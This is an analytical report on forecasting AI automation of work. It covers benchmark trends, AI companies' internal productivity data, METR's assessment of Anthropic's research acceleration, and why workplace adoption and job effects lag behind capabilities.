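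METR found that maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best at the time of their release. It is much better established that approval is lower than test scores, and that alone is enough to delay the forecast date for reaching a given success rate. Suppose 80% of a model's changes pass the tests and maintainers would merge half of those, or 40% of the total. The log-odds of approval are then 1.8 lower than the log-odds of passing the tests. METR's time horizons imply a gain of about 1.7 in log-odds a year, so models would need about another year to reach 80% approval.

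The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*, a French comparison from September 2026, lists FrontierCode as a benchmark for code that is ready to merge. Two more recent models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 54.4% and 53.3% on it. FrontierCode has different problems from SWE-bench, so these scores don't show how much models have improved since METR's study, but they suggest that models are still far from routinely writing mergeable code.

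### Creative work

AI agents had their earliest successes on the Remote Labor Index in creative work. Mazeika and colleagues found that the few projects agents completed in 2025 were mostly audio and image work. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and designed logos. Evaluators also accepted two Halloween adverts that Manus made for Facebook, which had to combine the client's food photographs with a discount code.

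Most of these jobs end in a single picture or sound file. Agents did worse when several pieces had to fit together. In some architecture projects, the same house looked different from one view to the next. Some voice-overs also sounded robotic. One project called for a 60-second animated advert for a tree-care company that followed a recorded voice-over. Newer models make smoother animations and match them better to the voice, but even Fable 5's version was not good enough for a client.

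GDPval is a blind test judged by experts, and the occupations it covers include journalists, editors, film and video editors, and producers. Transformer lists editors among the occupations in which Claude Opus 4.1 matched or outdid professionals on much of the work. Opus 4.1 was also the best model on appearance, such as the layout of slides and documents, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. But the editing tasks come with a clear brief and all the material, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would decide what a magazine should commission.

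The experts in GDPval judged as fellow professionals, and the evaluators in the Remote Labor Index were told to judge as clients. Their judgments can differ from each other's and from the audience's. A client may like a logo that designers consider derivative, and a novelist may reject a short story for an ending that most readers enjoy. A publisher or record company that wants to know whether AI work will sell needs to test it on readers or listeners without telling them who made it.

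Both benchmarks also evaluate a single finished piece, so they don't measure the advantage of asking an AI system for ten logos and choosing the best. That advantage is much smaller for an animation or a set of building plans, because checking ten versions takes hours.

### When might AI complete half of the projects?

The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. A forecaster can extrapolate this trend in at least two ways.

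If the rate keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 50% in spring 2028. It rose by 13.3 points in eight months, or 1.66 a month, and at that pace the remaining 34.2 points would take 20.6 months.

If the log-odds of success rise in a straight line, the odds grow by the same factor each month. The success rate rose from 2.5% (log-odds of −3.66) to 15.8% (−1.67) in eight months, a gain of 1.99 in log-odds, or 0.249 a month. At that pace, it would reach 50%, where the log-odds are zero, after another 6.7 months, in early 2027.

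| Automation rate | Straight line in log-odds | Straight line in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | September 2026 | turn of 2026–27 |
| 50% | early 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 90% | late 2027 | spring 2030 |

The choice of line moves the 50% date by more than a year and the 90% date by more than two years. Two readings can't show which line is right, because both lines pass exactly through them. The log-odds line has the advantage of never going above 100%, but it rises very fast, by about 3 log-odds units a year, roughly seven times the yearly gain in the MIT study of office tasks.

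The two results also come from different set-ups. In 2025, agents could spend at most $30 on each project, and each piece of work cost $2.34 on average to produce. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Each agent now gets up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acts as a demanding client and sends the work back until it accepts it or the budget runs out.

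Some of the improvement must come from these changes, but nobody has run the 2025 models in the new set-up to measure how much. The effect could be large. In the original tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it used a mouse and a screen, though the difference is only two projects. If the new set-up alone would have doubled the launch rate to 5%, the raw figures overstate how fast the models themselves improved. In that case, the log-odds line reaches 50% around mid-2027 and the percentage line in late summer 2028.

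Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 4.2%, below the 6.5% that the log-odds line gives for that date and the percentage line's figure of about 9%. It may not be a comparable third point, because it ran in different software from the later models. Progress may have sped up after February, or the new set-up may have raised the later scores.

The small number of successes at launch adds uncertainty. If Manus had completed ten projects instead of six, the log-odds line would reach 50% in April 2027, more than two months later than it does now.

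Cost could delay the point at which clients benefit. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, each completed project would cost $949, including the cost of failed attempts, more than the average freelancer's price of $633. The true figure is lower because Fable 5 did not need the full amount for most projects. Even so, a client who tried the model first and hired a freelancer when it failed might not save money yet. A 50% automation rate would also measure only what AI can do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* examines the separate question of how clients' orders to freelancers are changing.

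A third measurement with the July 2026 set-up would narrow the dates more than any further analysis of the first two. The log-odds line predicts a rate of about 45% by mid-January 2027, and the percentage line predicts about 26%. With 240 projects, chance would rarely move the result by more than six percentage points, so a third measurement could distinguish between the two predictions.

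## What does evidence from inside the AI companies show?

Researchers inside AI companies give agents work that nobody has done yet, whereas benchmarks usually use tasks that someone has already finished. The company can record what the researchers asked for, how long the agents ran, how much the agents cost and whether anyone used the results. It can also test models months before releasing them. These records mostly cover AI research and software engineering, so they are weaker evidence about the work of lawyers or illustrators.

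### Who decides what the public sees

Each company chooses what to publish. OpenAI released detailed figures in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but only for a single period, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Anthropic let METR examine internal data for 11 weeks, on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report.

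The companies have reasons both to publish this evidence and to withhold it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and evidence of rapid progress may attract investors but also alarm regulators. Detailed figures also help competitors. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes how OpenAI accepted that drawback when it published its perplexity scores, which measure how well its models predict text.

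### Shares of code and research

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The two shares may not be comparable, because new code can include code that a company never merges. Neither share measures the work of deciding what the code should do. If a researcher spends a week planning an experiment and Claude then writes all the code for it in ten minutes, the AI-written share is 100%.

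Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

A comment on Kwa's note explains the main difficulty. Suppose a researcher used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and every experiment needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only run twice as many experiments, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means either that researchers now use much more code for each idea or that much of the code is worth less. Another comment suggests that developers test more product ideas than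 before but find good ones about as often.

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of it while people supervise. This resembles a rating of 4 on Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share could also rise without AI replacing any human work, if Claude runs many small experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run.

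OpenAI measures agent use in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous work by an agent. In its September report, OpenAI said its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October, the figure was 5.7 per researcher per day, and the median researcher's agent use would have cost about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. These figures measure effort, so hours an agent spends on a failed approach count as much as hours that produce something useful.

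People still do most of the high-level planning. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's two latest flagship models. Some researchers working on pretraining, the first stage, said they had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

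### Success rates by task length

OpenAI also estimates how long each delegated task would have taken a person and how often agents succeed. The first two rows of the table come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The other two are rough calculations that treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit a straight line to their log-odds of success.

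| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The September and November releases are not directly comparable. In September, OpenAI counted some tasks completed with human help as successes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to a Ukrainian news report, Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. TechRadar describes the November figures as rates of completion without human intervention, and Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its method.

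In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents still failed at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so this milestone is closer to a first successful demonstration than to reliable performance.

The success rates partly depend on which tasks researchers delegate, as OpenAI warns. If researchers learn which tasks suit agents and do the rest themselves, the success rate rises even if the model stays the same. The rate understates the models' improvement if researchers delegate harder tasks as the models get better.

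### Minutes or hours?

Naam argues that these records contradict the forecasts based on benchmarks. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's time horizons using the Epoch Capabilities Index gives roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening.

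Part of the gap probably comes from how the two measures count human time. METR times skilled people who do not know the project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task that METR rates at three hours could count as 20 or 30 minutes at OpenAI. A factor of ten would reduce the gaps to 4.1 and 3.3, but ten is the upper end of the estimate.

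The tasks also differ. OpenAI's are less tidy than METR's because they are whatever its researchers wanted done, and a researcher may have left out something essential. Researchers may also do an easy ten-minute job themselves, because explaining it would take as long, and delegate the awkward short ones.

Failures unrelated to task length shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail at every length because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. With a success–duration slope of −2.0, typical of METR's results for single models, these failures shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of almost five and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, and he says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his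 overall conclusions much. But the example shows that the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of the adjustment.

Naam's claim about growth also depends on the success rate chosen. In the table above, the 80% horizon grows so slowly between March and October that it would take about a year and a half to double. The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's 131 days. The calculated 80% horizon is also much less certain than the 50% horizon. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes.

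Naam is right that an 80% horizon of nine hours, extrapolated from a benchmark, does not mean a manager can hand a nine-hour job to an AI. He notes that METR and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, had expected real work to be harder than the benchmark. His evidence that progress on real work is slow is weaker, because it depends on the 80% horizon.

The internal data still imply later dates than METR's tests. The 50% horizon would have to double 6.2 times to grow from 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 to a working month of 167 hours. At five months per doubling, it would reach that length in about May 2029. The same calculation from METR's measurements gave dates between January 2027 and February 2028. The 2029 date rests on only two readings, but they come from tasks that researchers wanted done, including the unclear requests and faulty tools that come with them.

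### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail. The most thorough outside study of its records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training, staff surveys and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic refused a few of METR's data requests.

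METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considers this estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster around October 2025. METR estimates that scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and without particular models. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly every version showed progress at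 about twice the earlier speed.

Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for this, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are the only part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

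Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors, which is easier than moving the frontier. METR adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows frontier models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The OpenAI rate is 17% faster, which is far from a doubling. The two figures cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index, so they can't rule out a larger acceleration, but they are a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

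Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its report of about 100 pages. METR was able to say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. It accepts that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show other companies how to go faster.

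METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so METR does not seem to have protected the company. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI use causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI use accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9 and other causes account for the remaining 0.18.

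The timing fits this estimate, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers also told METR that AI had accelerated their work a great deal, mostly by assisting them. Hiring or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but according to 80,000 Hours' account of the report, neither can explain why it has lasted. METR is also confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not start growing faster.

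However, AI companies use computing power for much more than training. A post on Hyperdimensional, a blog whose author works at OpenAI, points out that they have greatly increased the amount they use to run models, including the agents that write code and design experiments. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

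Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model to separate the two causes. Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and the computing power is useless without ideas to test. The model, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, including work done by AI, and C is the computing power available for research. Suppose AI increases L by a factor of 1.9 and the company increases C by the same factor to test the extra ideas. Progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.9^0.55, or 1.42, times as fast. AI's direct contribution is therefore 0.42 of the additional 0.9, or 47%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half once research compute is included.

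This does not necessarily contradict METR. Tadepalli argues that better AI gives a company a reason to buy more computing power, because each researcher can use more of it. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power for that reason, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction between better models and more computing power matters for forecasts because a company can keep benefiting from better models but cannot increase its spending at the same rate forever.

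### Do people know how much faster they work?

Staff estimates of the benefit are far larger than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

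Under Greenblatt's formula, twelve times as much research labour, with unchanged computing power, would make progress almost four times as fast. A 1.9-fold speed-up would need only 3.2 times as much labour. The formula may be wrong, and only some employees use the newest model, but the poll is hard to reconcile with the benchmark scores.

The word "productive" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. According to the post, that is very unlikely. Another outside estimate, in *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x in early 2026,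 before Anthropic announced Mythos.

METR's own 2025 experiment is a good reason for caution. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large open-source projects for years, asked them to list real tasks from those projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか*, an article in Japanese, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In fact, tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

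The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In an update, METR (2026) said developers were probably getting more benefit from AI by early 2026, and its raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. But METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably measure how long people worked when they ran several agents at once. METR therefore considers the new data very weak evidence of how much faster developers have become.

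The 2025 result shows that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their speed, though it is too old to show that today's agents slow people down. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Part of the difference probably comes from tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. An analyst who produces ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but the work may be only slightly more valuable if the reader needed just two.

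In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. For a forecaster, the trend in benchmark scores is better evidence of acceleration than any of these self-reports, even though benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check.

### How a feedback loop could make progress sudden

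If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed up the research further. Whether this leads to steady or explosive growth depends on how much progress each additional speed-up requires.

Suppose AI research runs at twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles again after an amount of progress that used to take two years. At twice the old pace, this takes 12 months. In the middle column of the table, every later doubling requires the same amount of progress. In the last column, each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before, because the remaining problems are harder. For simplicity, the pace stays constant between doublings.

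| Pace compared with the old one | Months to the next doubling, same progress needed | Months to the next doubling, twice the progress needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 6 | 12 |
| 8 times | 3 | 12 |
| 16 times | 1.5 | 12 |

The middle column shows the sequence that 80,000 Hours warns about. Its intervals add up to less than two years however many doublings follow, so the model predicts an infinite pace by the two-year mark. Something would have to stop the process before then. In the last column, the pace doubles once a year, which is still very fast but not an explosion.

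Even the first few doublings would affect how quickly other work is automated. If time horizons grew four times as fast as METR's 131-day doubling time implies, success rates on tasks of a given length would rise from 10% to 90% in about eight months instead of 2.6 years, so a trend that had looked gradual would count as sudden.

Limited computing power could weaken the loop. In Greenblatt's formula, if the computing power for research stays fixed, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour. Tasks that AI cannot do would also take up a growing share of researchers' time. For reasons like these, OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for agent use and code.

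METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more information. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the report at length, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how close any of them might be.

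OpenAI's data are only weak evidence that the loop has had a modest effect so far. Its researchers used 11 times as much agent work in October as in May, while its index rose only slightly faster than Epoch AI's long-run estimate. But research done in October may not affect a finished model until months later, so a stronger effect might not be visible yet.

According to Hyperdimensional, this evidence shows only "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make a better version of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In "strong recursion", AI would plan and build its successor by itself. The post finds almost no evidence of that, and raises the question of who specifies the "well-specified tasks" on which METR measured the acceleration. Weak recursion can still speed up progress considerably, but as long as people have to choose the research directions and judge the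 results, the time this takes them limits the acceleration.

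## Why does use at work lag behind what the systems can do?

Researchers at AI companies start using a new model as soon as it exists, often months before its release. Other employers adopt new models much more slowly. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). The share using generative AI at work reached about 30 percent in early 2025 and levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s later that year. The median user spends five hours a week using it. If the average user also spends five hours and the average working week is 40 hours, workers use AI for less than 5 percent of all working hours.

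Only 22% of US firms tell the Census Bureau they use AI, though that share recently rose from 18% in eight months. Most firms are small, and each counts once however many people it employs. Larger firms are going further. In August 2026, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

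Many AI projects stall before they are useful. De Lima, Johnston and Malin, who analyse company surveys for S&P Global, report that firms consider only 37% of their AI initiatives from the past year live and delivering value. Only 22% of AI projects are meant to produce a system that works without human intervention.

### The cost of fitting AI to a firm

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculated when it would pay US firms to replace people with computer vision, software that recognises things in images. The researchers picked 420 tasks from O*NET, asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building one.

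One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, who spend about 6% of their time checking by eye whether ingredients have gone bad. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year in wages. In the study's main scenario, a vision system costs $1.77 million to develop and $243,000 a year to maintain. If the system lasts five years and the savings include employee benefits, as the study assumes, a bakery would need about 150 bakers to recover the engineering costs alone. In a cheaper scenario, with a small engineering team and free data and computing, it would still need about 40.

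Most firms are in the bakery's position. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the pay for vision tasks, or 49% in the cheaper scenario. If one system could do each task for the whole economy, the share would be 88%. But a vendor would have to win over thousands of firms, some of which would refuse to share their data. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may also be useless for finding tumours in ultrasound images.

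The study assumes that a firm has to adapt an AI model to each task. A firm that can use a general model unchanged avoids much of this cost, so 23% is probably too low for such tasks today. However, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, uses a newer model of firms' decisions and estimates that firms could profitably automate only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the newer model also includes partial automation of a task. Most of the savings come from partial automation, since the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. A firm may therefore never fully automate a task, even when it is technically possible.

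### Checking and review

Someone usually has to check what AI produces, and people do not check faster just because there is more work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced a "2×" mandate in June 2025. Engineers were to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it is added to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are likely to be better than average.

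It approached the target in the tenth month. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. The size of the effect is uncertain, with estimates of the average increase after a developer started using AI ranging from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method.

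The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

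The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure would not reveal code that is hard to maintain or faults that appear only after a year.

People also review less in some open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved with less scrutiny than core members did.

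### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is several steps away from a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain from AI remains after these steps, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

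| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, and with human effort unchanged, an x-fold increase in the output of one stage raises the output of the next by a factor of

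(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Twice as much code therefore gives 1.43 times as much output at the next stage, and even unlimited code gives only 1.59 times as much. Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code by 228%. Applying the formula five times predicts 9% more releases, close to the 10% that the researchers measured. They call the model highly stylised, so the close match is not strong evidence for it.

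Agents raised the number of pull requests by more than this formula predicts, probably because they also do some of the work after the code is written. The bottleneck is moving towards the later stages, and the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take over more of that later work.

More releases have not led to more use. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Total ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome browser extensions fell. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people lack the time to find and try them. Their data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, where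 AI may be helping more.

### Liability and licensing

The software company in He and colleagues' study was free to reduce human review, but in some professions the law or an insurer requires a qualified person to approve the work. Even if AI prepares structural calculations faster, an engineer can sign only as many sets as they have time to check, unless the law lets someone else sign.

Evidence on how much such rules delay AI is much weaker than evidence on costs or review. Hartley and colleagues found that office and administrative workers use AI less than one would expect from their tasks, while managers use it more. They suggest legal or workplace rules, workplace norms and personal preference as possible reasons, but tested none of them. De Lima and colleagues report that 51% of respondents named data privacy and security as a limitation of generative AI. That may partly be a concern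 about liability, but it includes many other worries.

### Reorganising the work

Firms may also have to change how they work before a new technology makes them more productive. The classic example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. By the early 1920s they supplied just over half, and electrification began to raise manufacturing productivity noticeably.

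Factories had used a single steam engine to drive all their machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor brought only a modest benefit. The greater gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Many owners waited until their old factories had worn out before making this change.

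In a possible modern parallel, He and colleagues found that AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Svanberg and colleagues leave long-term reorganisation out of their cost model, but cite electrification as an example of how important such reorganisation can become.

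### Does diffusion set the pace?

Some researchers conclude from such delays that the speed of AI progress matters less than it seems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan presents work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor that separates invention, product development and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Diffusion begins when early users try the product and continues as people adjust what they do to suit it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the main claim, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. If that is right, the date when a model can do a month-long task is a poor guide to when employers will stop paying people for such tasks.

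One reply is that software reaches users much faster than machinery did. Nobody has to build a new factory to use a chatbot, and a vendor can give millions of existing customers a better model overnight. By the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, more than a third of US workers used generative AI at work. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025, and a year later more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub carried its signature.

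Those figures measure how quickly people begin to use AI, whereas David measured how much of the factories' power came from motors. The share of working hours in which people use AI is a fairer comparison. By the rough calculation above, that share is just under 5%, about the same as the share of factory power that motors supplied in 1899. AI reached that level in three years, while motors took almost two decades. However, AI may do only part of the work in the hours when people use it.

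oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a different objection. Effects may arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Agents can already write some of the code that connects them to a firm's records, and the software company in He and colleagues' study used AI to review the additional code that AI had written. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument describes the present well. It is less convincing as a forecast for work where AI can reduce the delays itself, and more convincing where a regulator or a customer has to change first.

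### The dispute over jobs

If deployment is slow, its effects on total employment should still be small, and most studies of the whole economy find that they are. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks language models could speed up. They found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out very large-scale displacement. Yet the average worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, a much higher risk than these findings suggest.

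Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the US economy, which it defines as causing explosive growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two, the share of income that goes to owners of capital, has been rising for a long time, so its continued rise is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

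The main disagreement is about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported that employment of early-career workers had fallen in exposed occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the analysis every month with payroll records from 25,000 firms. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, these rates had produced a gap of about 18%. Across all ages, employment grew even in the most exposed occupations, by 1.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed.

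The decline among young workers is compatible with the lack of an effect on total employment. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38% of all jobs. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, they hold about 2.8% of all jobs in the most exposed occupations. An 18% shortfall in those jobs would be about 0.5% of total employment, which a study of the whole economy could easily miss.

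AI may not be the cause of the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to it. Lambert and Schindler also found this fall but could explain it by remote work, according to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Jobs done mostly on a computer are both more exposed to AI and easier to do from home, and firms may find it harder to train beginners remotely. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the decline after controlling for remote work and interest rates.

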